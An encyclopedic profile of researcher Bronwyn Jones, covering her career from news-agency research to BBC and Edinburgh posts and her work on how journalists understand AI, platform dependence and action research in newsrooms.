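# Bronwyn Jones: career and research on AI in journalism and public service media

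## Career: from news agency research to AI at the BBC and BRAID

Bronwyn Jones is a social scientist and former BBC journalist who studies the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in news production. Most of her research concerns public service media, meaning broadcasters and online news providers, such as the BBC, that have a public remit and usually depend on public money. Like any news organisation, a public broadcaster has to consider whether an AI tool is accurate and worth the cost. Jones mostly studies two further questions it faces: whether the tool fits its remit, and whether its staff understand the tool well enough to answer for what it produces.

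Jones holds two posts. At the University of Edinburgh, she is a Translational Fellow on the national research programme Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), sharing knowledge between academic research and the media industry. She is also Research Lead at the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures (RIC), part of the BBC's technology research department, BBC Research and Development (BBC R&D). Her university staff profile lists both posts, along with her leadership of BRAID's strand on public media and democracy. The BBC is involved in both posts, but only the fellowship is a university job.

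### BRAID and RIC

The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, pays for BRAID. In *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, the council's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), says the programme aims to bring the arts, humanities and social sciences into work on responsible AI. UKRI uses that term to mean developing and using AI in ways that deal with ethical concerns and keep the risk of bad consequences low. The "divides" are between academic, industrial, policy and regulatory work on the subject. Ewa Luger and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, both Edinburgh professors, direct the programme in partnership with BBC R&D and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society.

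*Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, from Edinburgh's Institute for Design Informatics, puts the investment in the programme at £15.9 million. BRAID distributes much of this as grants. Ten scoping projects shared £2.2 million in 2024 to work out what responsible AI would mean in education, policing, the creative industries and other sectors. According to UKRI, BRAID has also awarded 25 fellowships, which place researchers with partners including Microsoft, the schools inspectorate Ofsted and the BBC. Three-year demonstrator projects began in January 2025, and the programme commissioned seven artworks for that summer's Edinburgh festivals. Design Informatics lists Jones alongside Luger as a member of the BRAID team.

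BRAID seems to have started as a shorter programme. Edinburgh College of Art's *BRAID* still describes it as lasting three years, and the first grant, on which the university records Jones as a researcher, ran from November 2022 to November 2025. Design Informatics and UKRI both now give its length as six years, but Design Informatics has it ending in November 2028 and UKRI in May 2029. UKRI's date is safer because it comes from the funder's side and from a page that UKRI updated in October 2026.

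RIC is a much smaller body. In a job advertisement reposted on the listings site Jobijoba, the BBC described it as a new independent research centre with 12 partner organisations and a £1.9 million Future Leaders Fellowship grant. UKRI awards these fellowships to individual researchers, and the holder here is Rhianne Jones of BBC R&D, who is listed in UKRI's *75 new Future Leaders Fellows and upcoming rounds announced*. The centre's claim to independence therefore rests on its funding, since its premises and director are the BBC's. These ties don't make the research unsound, but they are relevant when reading RIC's work on the BBC.

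Rhianne Jones, who leads RIC, has been one of Bronwyn Jones's regular co-authors. She has a PhD in digital media, and according to the Open Data Institute's *Rhianne Jones* she runs a BBC research programme on the responsible development and use of data-driven technology. Her position gives their joint work a route into BBC technology, policy and strategy that an outside academic would have to negotiate.

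### Journalism and the doctorate

Jones was previously a reporter. According to Edinburgh College of Art, where she has her office, she worked in journalism for 15 years, covering regional and international affairs in English, French and Italian. The college also lists her PhD in journalism and technology, which she took at Liverpool John Moores University. The title page of her thesis, *Social Media @ Global News Agencies*, gives her full name and the date November 2015, while the university's repository lists her as "Jones, B" and dates the thesis 2016.

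News agencies gather text, pictures and video and sell them to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Agence France-Presse (AFP), the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters supply a large share of the world's original international reporting, so changes in how they work can affect audiences who never notice the agency's name. Jones thought scholars had neglected news agencies, especially their technology. She studied what part social media played in the three agencies' news production and how their staff understood these services. The research covered 2009 to 2015, when the agencies opened Twitter and Facebook accounts and wrote their first rules for using them.

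She sorted week-long samples of the agencies' own posts by the kind of activity they showed. She then analysed the framing of the agencies' social media guidelines, meaning how each document defined the problem, where it located the cause and what remedy it offered. She also interviewed agency staff and did some observation to get the working journalists' perspective.

In their posts, the agencies mostly used Twitter and Facebook to distribute their own material, with headlines, captions and credits in the usual agency style. They had adopted some of the networks' conventions, such as hashtags and mentions of other accounts, and often adapted them for newsroom purposes. For example, a hashtag could serve as a slug, the short label that identifies a story on the wire. Conversation with other users was limited. The guidelines presented social media as both an opportunity and a risk, and encouraged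 staff to use it with caveats, leaving some room for a journalist's own judgement. Interviewees reported growing use of pictures and accounts from the public, but as a last resort. They distrusted such material and tended to move the conversation off the platform.

Jones called the outcome "professional sociability", a new ethic in which journalists take part in social networks on professional terms. They monitor what others post and build a public identity, while maintaining the boundary between professionals and everyone else. She placed this within a broader idea, "cultures of practice", meant to connect a newsroom's technology, daily work and professional values. In this view, technology changes journalists' routines, but journalists also adapt it to their existing norms.

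Three case studies and a set of interviews can show how an ethic works, but not how widely the profession shares it. Jones listed the risk of overstating social media use among the limits of her interview findings. Her research question probably has more lasting relevance to her later career than the findings do. It concerned how news workers understand a technology they did not design, and how their employer shapes that understanding. She has since worked on nearly the same question, with AI in place of Twitter.

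### From BBC chatbots to Edinburgh

Jones changed subject in 2019 with a study of the BBC's news chatbots, programs that deliver news as a conversation. By then she was a broadcast journalist for BBC News Online, and she wrote the study with Rhianne Jones, then a senior researcher in BBC R&D. They examined what the BBC had tried, at a time when press coverage of newsroom automation was excitable. They found that the bots were basic, did not use machine learning, in which software learns from examples, and had rarely become part of ordinary news production. Outside firms had built several of them, including a Facebook Messenger bot about Brexit, another for the 2017 general election, and a service on the messaging app WeChat for readers in Nigeria.

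The BBC wanted news that was more conversational and more personal to each reader, and the two researchers expected this strategy to bring in more machine learning. Even the simple bots were already changing working practices and raising editorial problems. Both researchers declared their BBC employment as an interest that the research might affect, and Jones's later work on the BBC has required the same disclosure.

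The two wrote a second article together in 2019, *Atomising the News: The (In)Flexibility of Structured Journalism*. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Structured journalism* defines the practice as reporting that goes directly into a database, from which a news organisation can draw digital products as it needs them. The journalist records events and the links between them, and the finished story becomes one of several possible outputs. BBC News Labs, the BBC's innovation team, hoped for stories that would adapt and connect across platforms (*Structured Journalism*, 2020). The word "(In)Flexibility" in the subtitle of *Atomising the News* suggests a more doubtful view.

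In September 2019 Jones, a newsroom sociologist, began work with Ewa Luger on ICE-AI, the first of several Edinburgh projects. Luger, the BRAID co-director, holds the chair of human-data interaction at Edinburgh. She studies how people understand and consent to computer systems, and the social and ethical problems that arise when they use complex data-driven ones. Edinburgh College of Art lists 15 years of earlier work on digital exclusion, a research post at Microsoft and work as a consultant ethicist to Microsoft Research from 2016 to 2020. Horizon CDT, the training centre where Luger took her doctorate in computer science, dates the doctorate to 2014 and her full professorship to 2022 in *Dr Ewa Luger*.

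The Intelligible Cloud and Edge AI (ICE-AI) project investigated what intelligibility contributes to the successful use of AI in news production, according to Luger and Jones's *Intelligible Cloud & Edge AI (ICE-AI) Catalyser Project* (2022). Intelligibility here means understanding a system well enough to act on it intentionally. The BBC was the project's partner, and funding came through PETRAS, a national centre for the security of internet-connected devices. The project's best-known product is *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2022), an interview study with BBC journalists.

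Shorter projects followed on the same theme. Design Informatics' *Constructing the Agenda* examined why public service media had made so little use of AI, and whether the cause was cost, capacity, distrust or a clash of values. According to the University of Edinburgh, PubVIA (Building Public Value via Intelligible AI) aimed to turn two years of embedded research at the BBC into systems that journalists could understand and use, through workshops and advice on guidelines. Luger led PubVIA, but by then Jones had a grant of her own as principal investigator.

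| Project | Dates | Jones's role |
|---|---|---|
| ICE-AI | September 2019 to May 2022 | Postdoctoral research associate |
| Constructing the Agenda | November 2021 to January 2022 | Project member, with Luger |
| Intelligible AI for Resilience in Public Service Journalism | May 2022 to January 2023 | Principal investigator |
| PubVIA | October 2022 to March 2023 | Co-investigator |
| Responsible AI and Public Media (an £8,500 BRAID Flex award) | June 2025 to July 2026 | Co-investigator |

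During the same period, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gave Jones a Postdoctoral Enrichment Award. In November 2022, she received a junior fellowship from the Leuven Institute for Advanced Study at KU Leuven in Belgium for a project on AI and reporting.

### Leaving the newsroom

For several years Jones worked as a journalist and a researcher at the same time. The University of Edinburgh's *Meet the Team* lists her as both a researcher on ICE-AI and a broadcast journalist with BBC News. She was still reporting when she took part in the Scottish AI Summit in March 2023. The summit's *Bronwyn Jones* describes her as dividing her time between BBC journalism and Edinburgh, with the translational fellowship already under way. An undated University of Edinburgh notice for a talk also describes her as "reporting the news while helping newsrooms navigate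 technological change at the BBC".

Jones's current profiles describe her as a former BBC journalist. She probably left that role after March 2024, when the university logged a media contribution by her titled "Journalism & research: Why I mix and match roles in my creative career". She still works inside the BBC as a researcher through the RIC post.

She was also a policy fellow at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), where she studied the risks that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) poses to journalism and public debate. A report on those risks followed in December 2024. The university's profile places the fellowship before both of her present posts. That order is very unlikely to be right for BRAID, where she was a Translational Fellow by March 2023, so the profile presumably means that the fellowship came before her move to RIC.

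In 2025 she published a book chapter with Luger on power in public service journalism and an article with Rhianne Jones on research carried out alongside BBC journalists. She is also affiliated with the Public Tech Media Lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The university's listing, *Bronwyn Jones*, gives her title as Faculty Associate; an older version gave it as Media Fellow. Her stated interest there is how people's engagement with news changes when AI comes between them and the newsroom, and how the institutions of journalism and democracy might adapt.

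## Why journalists need to understand AI

Jones's main argument is that journalists lose control of their work when they cannot understand the AI used in it. Her main evidence comes from a study of the BBC that she published in 2022 with Rhianne Jones and Luger. They used documents to find out where the BBC had used AI in news production, then interviewed fourteen of its journalists about how they made sense of the technology.

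### Guesswork in the newsroom

AI was becoming common in BBC news production, but the journalists' understanding of it had not kept up. Many suspected that AI was all around them yet could not point to an example in the tools they used, which gave the study its title, *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'*. They filled the gaps with guesswork and imagination, mixing images of robots from films with their experience of voice assistants and search engines.

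Jones and her co-authors thought this gap in knowledge could stop journalists from using AI responsibly, questioning its output or adapting it to their needs. They thought it could also weaken journalists' reporting on AI in the rest of society. The interviews established the gap but did not document mistakes resulting from it.

The three researchers also argued that the gap was social and cultural as well as technical. In their view, better on-screen explanations would not be enough to close it, because a journalist's understanding also depends on colleagues, the employer and the profession. They therefore recommended work with individuals, organisations and the wider community. Luger and Jones, summarising the project behind the study, called intelligibility a primary barrier to adopting AI and described institutional readiness as low.

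Researchers have more often asked what journalists think of AI than what they know about it. *I know but I Imagine… Algorithmic Stories on the Borderline of Journalism* lists the 2022 study as one of only three that asked what journalists know.

### From understanding to control

The three researchers developed the argument in "Power Asymmetries in Public Service Journalism", a chapter in *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism* (2025), edited by D'Arma, Michalis and colleagues. The chapter is mostly conceptual but draws on the interviews and on workshops, documents and fieldwork at the BBC between 2020 and 2023.

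Jones keeps the ICE-AI project's demanding sense of intelligibility, in which understanding has to make intentional action possible. A journalist who could recite how a neural network works, but was no better able to decide whether to use one, would not have this kind of understanding. Agency is the capacity to choose among possible actions on practical and ethical grounds. Groups can also have agency, as when a newsroom's staff discuss a tool and reach a decision about it.

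Journalists who work with AI systems need to understand them to choose well, but the systems are hard for non-specialists to understand, so these journalists have less real choice than they appear to have. Jones and her co-authors call this the intelligibility–agency problem. It affects most occupations that use AI, but they think it matters more in public service media, where the public usually pays for the service and expects it to account for its decisions. An editor cannot fully account for a decision if nobody in the newsroom knows what the software contributed.

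They say journalists and their employers need this understanding to design or buy suitable systems, use them well, and report on AI critically. A reporter who does not notice AI in the newsroom may also miss it in a bank or a benefits office, and may find it harder to see through a company's sales claims.

### The example of a transcription tool

Transcription is a useful test of the argument because it is an ordinary task. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a broadly representative survey of 1,004 UK journalists, conducted from August to November 2024. Of the 31 tasks covered, journalists most commonly used AI for transcription and captioning, with 49% doing so at least monthly.

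Suppose a reporter uploads a recorded interview with a whistleblower to a transcription service and gets the text back a few minutes later. The 2025 chapter describes three obstacles to understanding what the service did with the recording.

The word "AI" covers many techniques and has different meanings in different fields. A reporter may associate it with chatbots or robots, not with transcription, and so may never think to consult the newsroom's AI guidance.

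AI is also hidden inside other products. Designers aim for a quick, easy interface, so a reporter using a transcription tool sees an upload button and then a page of text, but not the speech recognition models, data and cloud servers behind them. The screen may not show which words the software transcribed with low confidence, or which company now holds the recording.

The remaining obstacle is the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing how one becomes the other. Jones and her co-authors use the term for several situations. The supplier may be keeping its model secret, the model may be a neural network whose developers cannot say exactly how it reached a given output, or the explanation may require technical knowledge that the reporter lacks. These situations need different remedies. A contract can deal with secrecy and training reporters can deal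 with missing knowledge, but neither will make a neural network traceable, so in that case a newsroom has to rely mainly on testing what the system produces.

If the software drops the word "not" from a quotation, a reporter who knows that a fluent transcript can be wrong will check the quotation against the audio, but one who doesn't know this may publish it and will have to answer for the error. The chapter raises the concern that journalists will be blamed for systems they had little power to correct, and it also mentions the legal risk of libel. A reporter could also proofread the whole transcript without considering whether a confidential interview should have gone to an outside company at all.

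Better explanations within the software might help. *Explainability for experts* (Simkute, Luger and colleagues, 2021), which Jones co-wrote, proposed matching explanations to the user's expertise, the risk of the decision and the time available. An experienced reporter on deadline would see a different explanation from a novice with a week to explore a dataset. The proposal was made because, according to PETRAS's *New Publication about Making Algorithms More Explainable*, existing explanations are often hard to use and some encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The framework came from a review of research in psychology and human factors. The paper's example from journalism illustrates how the framework could work but is not evidence that it does.

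For a later doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), the lead author, Auste Simkute, interviewed scientists who used AI software and the people who developed it. Some of the scientists struggled to install and run the programs, and so never got as far as an explanation. The developers considered basic knowledge of machine learning necessary for responsible use, but the scientists were glad not to need it.

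Jones's definition suggests that a user needs to know enough to act. For the transcription service, that would include the errors it tends to make, where the recording goes and who is responsible for the result, but not the structure of the neural network.

### Two imbalances of power

The reporter in this example is at a disadvantage to the software, and the broadcaster is at a disadvantage to the company that sells it. Jones, Jones and Luger treat these as separate imbalances of power. The second is part of what media researchers call platform dependence, the reliance of news organisations on technology companies for tools, infrastructure and access to audiences.

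A few US companies, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, play a growing part in how the news industry develops and uses AI. They and some newer firms provide AI models and cloud computing, and technology companies also fund research, training and events for journalists. The BBC cannot afford to build many of its own models, so it buys them, licenses them or uses free versions. Many suppliers restrict the information a customer would need for an audit. They can also change a model, its price or the terms of access at any time, as social media companies have done. A newsroom that has organised its work around one transcription service would have to accept the change or reorganise.

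Adopting AI may also have a cultural effect. An analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review argues that it moves news work towards the priorities of platform companies, such as efficiency and calculability, which may not be what journalism or its audiences need.

In the Reuters Institute survey, 57% of journalists said their main outlet used only AI tools made by other organisations, and 9% said it used only its own. At publicly owned outlets, the most common answer was a mixture of the two, at 59%. Public media therefore seem somewhat less dependent on outside tools than the industry as a whole, which fits the chapter's view that the BBC has more room for manoeuvre than most.

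Each imbalance makes the other harder to correct. BBC teams have tracked and assessed AI tools since 2022, but suppliers keep adding AI features to software that staff already use. A routine update could add a transcription function that nobody decided to buy. A central team would struggle to catch every case unless journalists could recognise AI and report it.

### The proposed remedies

Jones and her co-authors group their recommendations under understanding, collaboration and governance. They criticise most newsroom training for only teaching staff to operate a new system. To improve understanding, they recommend adding shared glossaries, case studies from news work, schemes that pair editorial and technical staff, and time away from the rota to learn. They also suggest that each newsroom could have a designated person to answer questions about AI.

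The researchers want journalists involved while a tool is still being designed, with a real option to reject it. At the BBC, most journalists had played little part in such decisions. They became more confident that they could influence technology only when workshops gave them time and a purpose. Technologists also have a reason to want journalists involved, since BBC innovation teams said that getting newsrooms to adopt their tools was a core challenge.

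Governance would involve logging where AI is used in editorial work, assessing the risks and making clear who is responsible. For the transcription service, a broadcaster might test the software on a range of accents, require reporters to check quotations against the audio and forbid them to upload confidential interviews. It could do all this without the supplier's cooperation, but only if someone in the organisation knows that the service is in use.

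### How far the evidence goes

Fourteen interviews at one broadcaster can show that a problem exists and what it is like, but not how common it is, at the BBC or elsewhere. The 2025 chapter draws on three years of research but reports general insights without quoting the underlying data, so readers cannot check how well the material supports them. Two of its three authors also worked for the BBC when they wrote it.

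The fieldwork is also old now, having ended in 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for about a year at most and many journalists had little experience of generative AI. The BBC had a full AI policy and guidance by early 2024. Its journalists may well know more about AI now than they did during the fieldwork, but there is also more for them to understand.

*Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025), a separate BBC study, suggests that the problem was not confined to reporters. Between September and December 2023, Cools interviewed 22 data scientists, designers, lawyers, editorial leads and other specialists to find out how the BBC put its principles of transparency and explainability into practice, mainly in the systems that recommend programmes. When asked who was responsible for this, some interviewees named the editorial policy team, and others named the responsible AI team or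 the lawyers. One had no idea, and another said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility".

This complicates Jones's diagnosis, because teaching reporters about AI will not settle who has to explain a system when the specialists disagree. Dodds (2024) similarly warns that responsible AI becomes "window dressing" if news organisations govern journalists' use of AI without reforming their own practices. Jones's recommendations cover the organisation, but Cools's findings suggest that assigning responsibility should come early.

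Cools also recorded a case in which a BBC system recommended a light-hearted programme about liposuction to follow a serious documentary on eating disorders. An editor would probably have spotted the problem at once. The BBC already had some ways of bringing in editorial knowledge, including regular meetings between technical and editorial staff and logs of decisions. It introduced a wider governance framework in January 2024.

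Cools carried out the study from within BBC R&D's Responsible Innovation Team and thanked Bronwyn and Rhianne Jones for their guidance on the paper, so it is not a fully independent check. It is better read as evidence from a different group of staff than as a replication.

More recent evidence comes from a February 2026 report for the National Council for the Training of Journalists (NCTJ), which accredits journalism courses in the UK. *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (Spilsbury, 2026) drew on discussions with 14 journalists and editors from leading news organisations, all of whom used AI. Many reported a lack of AI literacy, which they felt was particularly marked among senior managers. Most journalists had taught themselves, with some training from their employers. Everyone wanted a human to keep control of decisions, but some doubted whether this would survive newsroom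 pressures.

So the shortage of knowledge that Jones described still existed in 2026, and it was not limited to the BBC. But this is another group of 14 people, so it cannot show how widespread the shortage is either.

The Reuters Institute survey is large enough to indicate scale, though it mostly measured use, training and attitudes. Only 32% of UK journalists said their main outlet provided AI training, compared with 57% at publicly owned outlets. A fifth of all respondents did not know how far their newsroom had integrated AI, which is at least consistent with Jones's account of a technology that is hard to see.

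The survey also supports her distinction between using AI and understanding it. Journalists who did better on a short test of AI knowledge tended to be more concerned about its ethical consequences, while those who used it every day were considerably less concerned. Senior staff used AI more often than their juniors, but Spilsbury's interviewees doubted that senior managers understood it. Because the survey was conducted at one point in time, it cannot show whether knowledge causes concern or use reduces it. Still, it gives little reason to assume that journalists will understand AI better just by using it more.

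### Whether understanding is enough

Some people in the industry would set a more modest goal than Jones does. The NCTJ is building AI literacy into its diploma, and a member of its AI taskforce, Rob Lang of Reuters, has said the real skill is judging the output. For many tasks this is probably right. A reporter can correct a transcript by listening to the recording, without knowing how speech recognition works. But checking the output does not help a journalist choose a supplier or protect a source, and it won't reveal a relevant story that an automated search left out.

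The Online Journalism Blog's *AI and "editorial independence"* questions the concern about dependence. It argues that editorial independence lies in how journalists manage their tools, not in which tools they use, and that treating AI as a biased actor distracts from bias within journalism. Jones could accept much of this, since she too wants journalists to manage AI deliberately. The disagreement is about how much journalists can manage a tool when another company decides what it does and what its users may know about it.

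A broadcaster may understand that it depends on a supplier and still be unable to do anything about it. Cools heard of a case where a large technology company would not disclose how its tool worked. A BBC legal representative described helping colleagues deal with the refusal, but that help would not necessarily have got them the information.

Jones and her co-authors argue that a broadcaster has to know how AI is changing its work before it can negotiate terms that protect its principles. In procurement, this means including public service values in the decision about what to buy, and in oversight, keeping enough evidence about a system to justify either using it or stopping. They say they are not "naively suggesting" that better governance would reverse the platforms' dominance.

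This answer is reasonable but limited. Knowledge lets a broadcaster ask for better terms, but getting them depends on whether it can switch suppliers. If every suitable supplier withholds the same information, the broadcaster must accept the risk or do without the tool. Doing without is realistic for transcription, which people can do by hand at some cost, but less realistic for the cloud services on which much of a broadcaster's output may run.

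Smaller organisations have even less room to bargain. In the Reuters Institute survey, 14% of journalists at independent outlets said their organisation provided AI training, compared with 50% at outlets belonging to conglomerates. Jones and her co-authors think the BBC should use its stronger position to set standards and share resources with other public broadcasters, partly through bodies such as the European Broadcasting Union. They hope this would give public media a more unified voice in dealing with technology companies.

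## Research from inside the newsroom

Jones thinks researchers should study how newsrooms adopt AI and also work alongside journalists to try to improve it. She and Rhianne Jones make this case in *Action research at the BBC*, which appeared in the journal *Journalism* in January 2025. The article draws on their BBC fieldwork from 2020 to 2023, including the interviews with fourteen journalists.

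It belongs to a special issue on the gap between people who study journalism and people who practise it. The European Journalism Observatory's *Applying action research to journalism at the doctoral level* (2026), an essay by a doctoral researcher, summarises each side's complaints. Journalists accuse academics of taking what they need for their research and being out of touch with newsroom pressures. Academics struggle to fit useful work around the demands of their own profession, and believe journalists mostly ignore their findings.

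### Action research and translation

Action research is done with the people studied and aims to change a practice as well as describe it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin popularised the term in the 1940s for a cycle of planning a change, making it and finding out its effects. Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones wanted to establish what BBC journalists knew about AI and to act on what they found.

They found that most journalists used ready-made tools and were otherwise "observers" of AI in their industry. Because the technology was hard to see, journalists could lose interest in it. In *Making news work*, a conference abstract, Jones and Jones (2024) reported that many journalists hoped AI would be objective and take over repetitive tasks, leaving more time for investigations, but also feared that it would introduce errors, lack empathy or make them redundant.

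The researchers describe much of their work as translational. According to The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom*, this means talking to journalists "using language and repertoire familiar to them" to convey unfamiliar ideas, so that researchers and journalists can understand each other's worlds. A researcher might, for example, compare an AI system's output to a tip from an unknown source, which any reporter knows how to check. The two researchers found that they and the journalists both wanted to improve public interest reporting.

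Jones told The Journalist's Resource that organisations like the BBC appreciate this translation, but that it has "got to be quick and it's got to be accessible". That requirement is hard to reconcile with her demanding idea of intelligibility. A journalist can read a definition of machine learning in a minute but needs longer to learn enough to choose or reject a tool, and the workshops gave some journalists that time.

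### Imagining future newsrooms

Jones and her colleagues held nine workshops. Three were speculative design sessions, each with six to ten BBC journalists, and the other six were discussions between academics and people from the media industry.

Speculative design uses imagined products to help people question the choices they face now. In the BBC sessions, journalists helped create plausible futures and visual material to go with them, then used these to examine what particular uses of AI would mean for their profession. The method suits people with little technical knowledge, because a journalist can judge what a tool would do to a news bulletin without being able to build it.

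The PubVIA project applied the same approach. Its team planned six workshops in which scenarios would prompt technologists and journalists to share what they knew, according to Design Informatics' *Building Public Value via Intelligible AI (PubVIA)*. The team also produced a 32-page toolkit, *Futures Thinking with Journalists* (2023), for researchers and innovators who want to run sessions in other newsrooms.

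The project covered voice assistants that read out the headlines, among other technologies. In a scenario exercise, a facilitator could describe a near future in which most people hear the news this way, and show the group a mock-up of the service. The journalists might ask who decides which story comes first when a listener hears only three, or how to correct a mistake the listener heard an hour ago. The technologists could say which of these problems they can fix and which depend on the company that makes the device.

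The group could then try consequence scanning, one of the methods that Luger and Jones recommend. Participants list the intended and unintended consequences of a product and decide which to encourage and which to prevent. They might welcome a spoken bulletin for blind listeners but object to letting the manufacturer choose the order of the stories. If they do the exercise before the broadcaster signs a contract, the broadcaster can still ask for control over the order.

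A drawback of scenarios is that whoever writes them influences the discussion. A group working to improve an imaginary voice assistant may never ask whether the broadcaster should offer one. Having journalists help create the scenarios reduces this risk, but the organisers still choose the subject and the participants.

### Discussions with academics and industry

Jones hosted the six discussions with Luger and Peter Bell, another Edinburgh colleague. The discussions seem to have been the main activity of Constructing the Agenda, the short project that began in November 2021. They covered law and regulation, journalism, values and ethics, language and voice technology, inequality and sustainability, and work and labour.

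The Centre for Data, Culture & Society's *Public Service Media & AI* highlights two conclusions. Public service media needed to work out what their founding values mean in a digital environment and how to build them into their systems. They also needed to involve the people who use the technology, both citizens and staff, in designing it.

According to the University of Edinburgh's notes on the work and labour discussion, participants wanted broadcasters to pay workers fairly for taking part in conversations about AI. They also asked whether it might be better for workers to ask questions about a system than for experts to explain it to them. In examples from fieldwork, written documentation often existed but did not help ordinary users, who needed to talk to someone. This supports Jones's preference for working with journalists in person.

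They also raised problems that training could not solve. A broadcaster might unknowingly contribute to exploiting workers if its AI supplier subcontracts the labelling of training data to an unethical firm. Managers often justify automation by saying it will free up time for creative work, and the group asked whether anyone should study a system over its whole life to see if it does.

The notes list eleven participants. Seven worked at universities, two were BBC researchers, and the other two came from the Trades Union Congress and the European Broadcasting Union. None is listed as a working journalist, although Jones, one of the hosts, was still reporting for the BBC. The discussion was a good way to collect research questions about newsroom staff, but it did little to include those staff.

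### What the workshops achieved

The main effect the researchers observed was that the journalists became more confident they could influence technology. This finding is the researchers' own general account of three sessions, which had at most 30 places in total. It also concerns how much influence the journalists felt they had. To show that the journalists gained any influence, the researchers would need a case where the BBC changed or rejected a tool because of what journalists said.

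Besides the toolkit, the projects produced a short review of the risks of generative AI, written for reporters and news leaders. The University of Edinburgh lists the review among PubVIA's outputs.

Other effects were only hoped for or planned. PubVIA was meant to help BBC policy and strategy teams write guidelines on AI and to give the BBC's design teams a collection of scenarios for training staff. The BBC had AI guidance by early 2024, but it is unclear how much the project contributed to it. Luger and Jones report finding that workshops and speculative design "can help build resilience" against harm from AI, but they do not say how they measured this. Under "impact", they mention the adoption of their strategy at the BBC and elsewhere but give no example.

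According to the European Journalism Observatory, the two researchers named measuring impact as one of the practical challenges of the work, along with finding money for long studies and keeping journalists interested. The essay's author also had trouble measuring results in a study of community media in India. One sign of success there was that a radio station chose climate justice, a subject the author had introduced, as its theme for 2026. An equivalent sign at the BBC would be a newsroom that kept running the exercises after the researchers left.

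### Managers and time

Jones says researchers need the support of newsroom leaders to get journalists released from their normal duties for workshops. The journalists valued the sessions as a chance to reflect and a break from what she called the "hamster wheel" of production.

Her remark also suggests another explanation for the rise in confidence. People may feel more capable after spending a few hours away from deadlines and being asked for their opinion, whatever the subject. A session on a different subject, or ordinary AI training of the same length, would help show how much the speculative design contributed.

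Protected time is easier to arrange at the BBC than in a newsroom with five reporters. But the Indian study suggests that small organisations can be more open to this kind of research than large, established ones. The study cost almost nothing, so a lack of money need not rule the method out, though someone still has to give up the time.

### Studying one's own employer

Jones and her co-author on the action research article both worked for the BBC while studying it, which gave them easier access to its staff. Jones also knew the newsroom's vocabulary and pressures from her own shifts, which made the translation easier.

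Trust helps in this kind of research. At Khabar Lahariya, one of the three organisations in the Indian study, staff had dealt with many academics and saw them as a distraction. They let the researcher observe but declined to take part in the practical phase. BBC journalists had more reason to expect that a colleague would understand their work and still be there afterwards.

Jones and Jones argue that researchers should have "skin in the game", a personal stake in the outcome, and should openly state the values behind their work. They combined an insider's knowledge of the BBC with an outsider's academic perspective. According to the abstract, the paper discusses both the benefits and the shortcomings of this combination.

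The researcher's stake in the organisation is also the main objection to this kind of research. An employee may avoid conclusions that would embarrass the employer, perhaps without noticing, and colleagues may be less frank with someone they will meet again at work. In action research, the people who judge whether a workshop succeeded are also often the people who designed it. According to the European Journalism Observatory essay, participants who have known a researcher for a long time may be reluctant to criticise the project in interviews.

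Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones disclosed their positions in their abstract, which describes them as "a journalist and a research scientist at the BBC" who are also academic researchers. Bronwyn Jones spoke as an academic when she discussed the article with The Journalist's Resource. Readers can allow for a possible bias because of the disclosure, but they cannot judge its size or direction from the disclosure alone.

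The findings offer some reassurance about the research's independence because they are unflattering to the BBC. Its journalists had little influence over the tools they used, and the wider project found that institutions were poorly prepared for AI. The authors were evidently able to criticise their employer, but their criticisms also support the case for more research and workshops like theirs. A finding that the workshops had failed would have been stronger evidence of independence.

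RIC seems to have opened after this fieldwork ended, so its status matters mostly for Jones's later research. The Jobijoba job advertisement that calls the centre independent also says its work requires collaboration with the BBC. An older profile at the University of Wisconsin–Madison says Jones has one role in academia and one in industry, and the industry role is evidently the one at RIC. "Industry" is a fair description of a post inside BBC R&D, whoever pays for it. RIC may well be free to choose its questions and publish what it finds, but its researchers still depend on the BBC's cooperation.

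### Comparison with the Associated Press

*AI Hype and its Function*, by Schaetz and Schjøtt, is a similar study of the Associated Press (AP), one of the news agencies in Jones's doctorate. It covers AP's attempt to work with data scientists from US universities to develop AI tools for five local newsrooms. The researchers, who had no part in running the programme, observed dozens of online meetings over eight months in 2023, including private ones between AP's managers and newsroom staff.

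One project gave the newspaper El Vocero in Puerto Rico a program that wrote weather alerts, replacing a journalist who had to keep refreshing the National Hurricane Center's website. Another gave the Brainerd Dispatch in Minnesota a program that turned police logs into short news stories, but the developers had to limit it to three law enforcement agencies because each agency formatted its records differently.

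Schaetz and Schjøtt studied how people's expectations of AI affected the programme, whether or not those expectations were accurate. The prospect of a transformed industry helped AP win grant money and persuade newsrooms to take part. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, attendance at AP's webinars rose from under 100 to more than 1,500, before the local projects had produced many results. Managers then had to lower expectations by reminding the newsrooms that the projects were experiments.

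The newsrooms had hoped to save time but found that people had to check the work at several stages. Schaetz told Cho in *Q&A with Nadja Schaetz* that AI often brought new forms of work. The study did not settle the Edinburgh discussion's question of whether automation frees up creative time, because nobody had rigorously measured the hours saved. Aimee Rinehart, one of the programme's managers, said the tools had saved reporters some time but called the broader promise "marketing terminology" that "hasn't really been proven". The tools date from 2023, and current ones may need less checking.

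Outside observers can report awkward facts about the programme more easily than the people who ran it, who would be writing about themselves or their colleagues. For example, *The Dynamics of the AI Rollout in Newsrooms* (Bruns, 2024), a set of notes on a talk by Schaetz, records that high expectations brought the programme resources and that its managers were promoted.

But Schaetz and Schjøtt were not complete outsiders. AP's managers had met them through earlier research and invited them in when many newsrooms did not want academics to see how uncertain they were about AI. The two researchers therefore also depended on AP's goodwill. They are close to Jones's field too. Both co-wrote the introduction to the special issue that contains her article, and Schaetz is affiliated with the same laboratory in Wisconsin.

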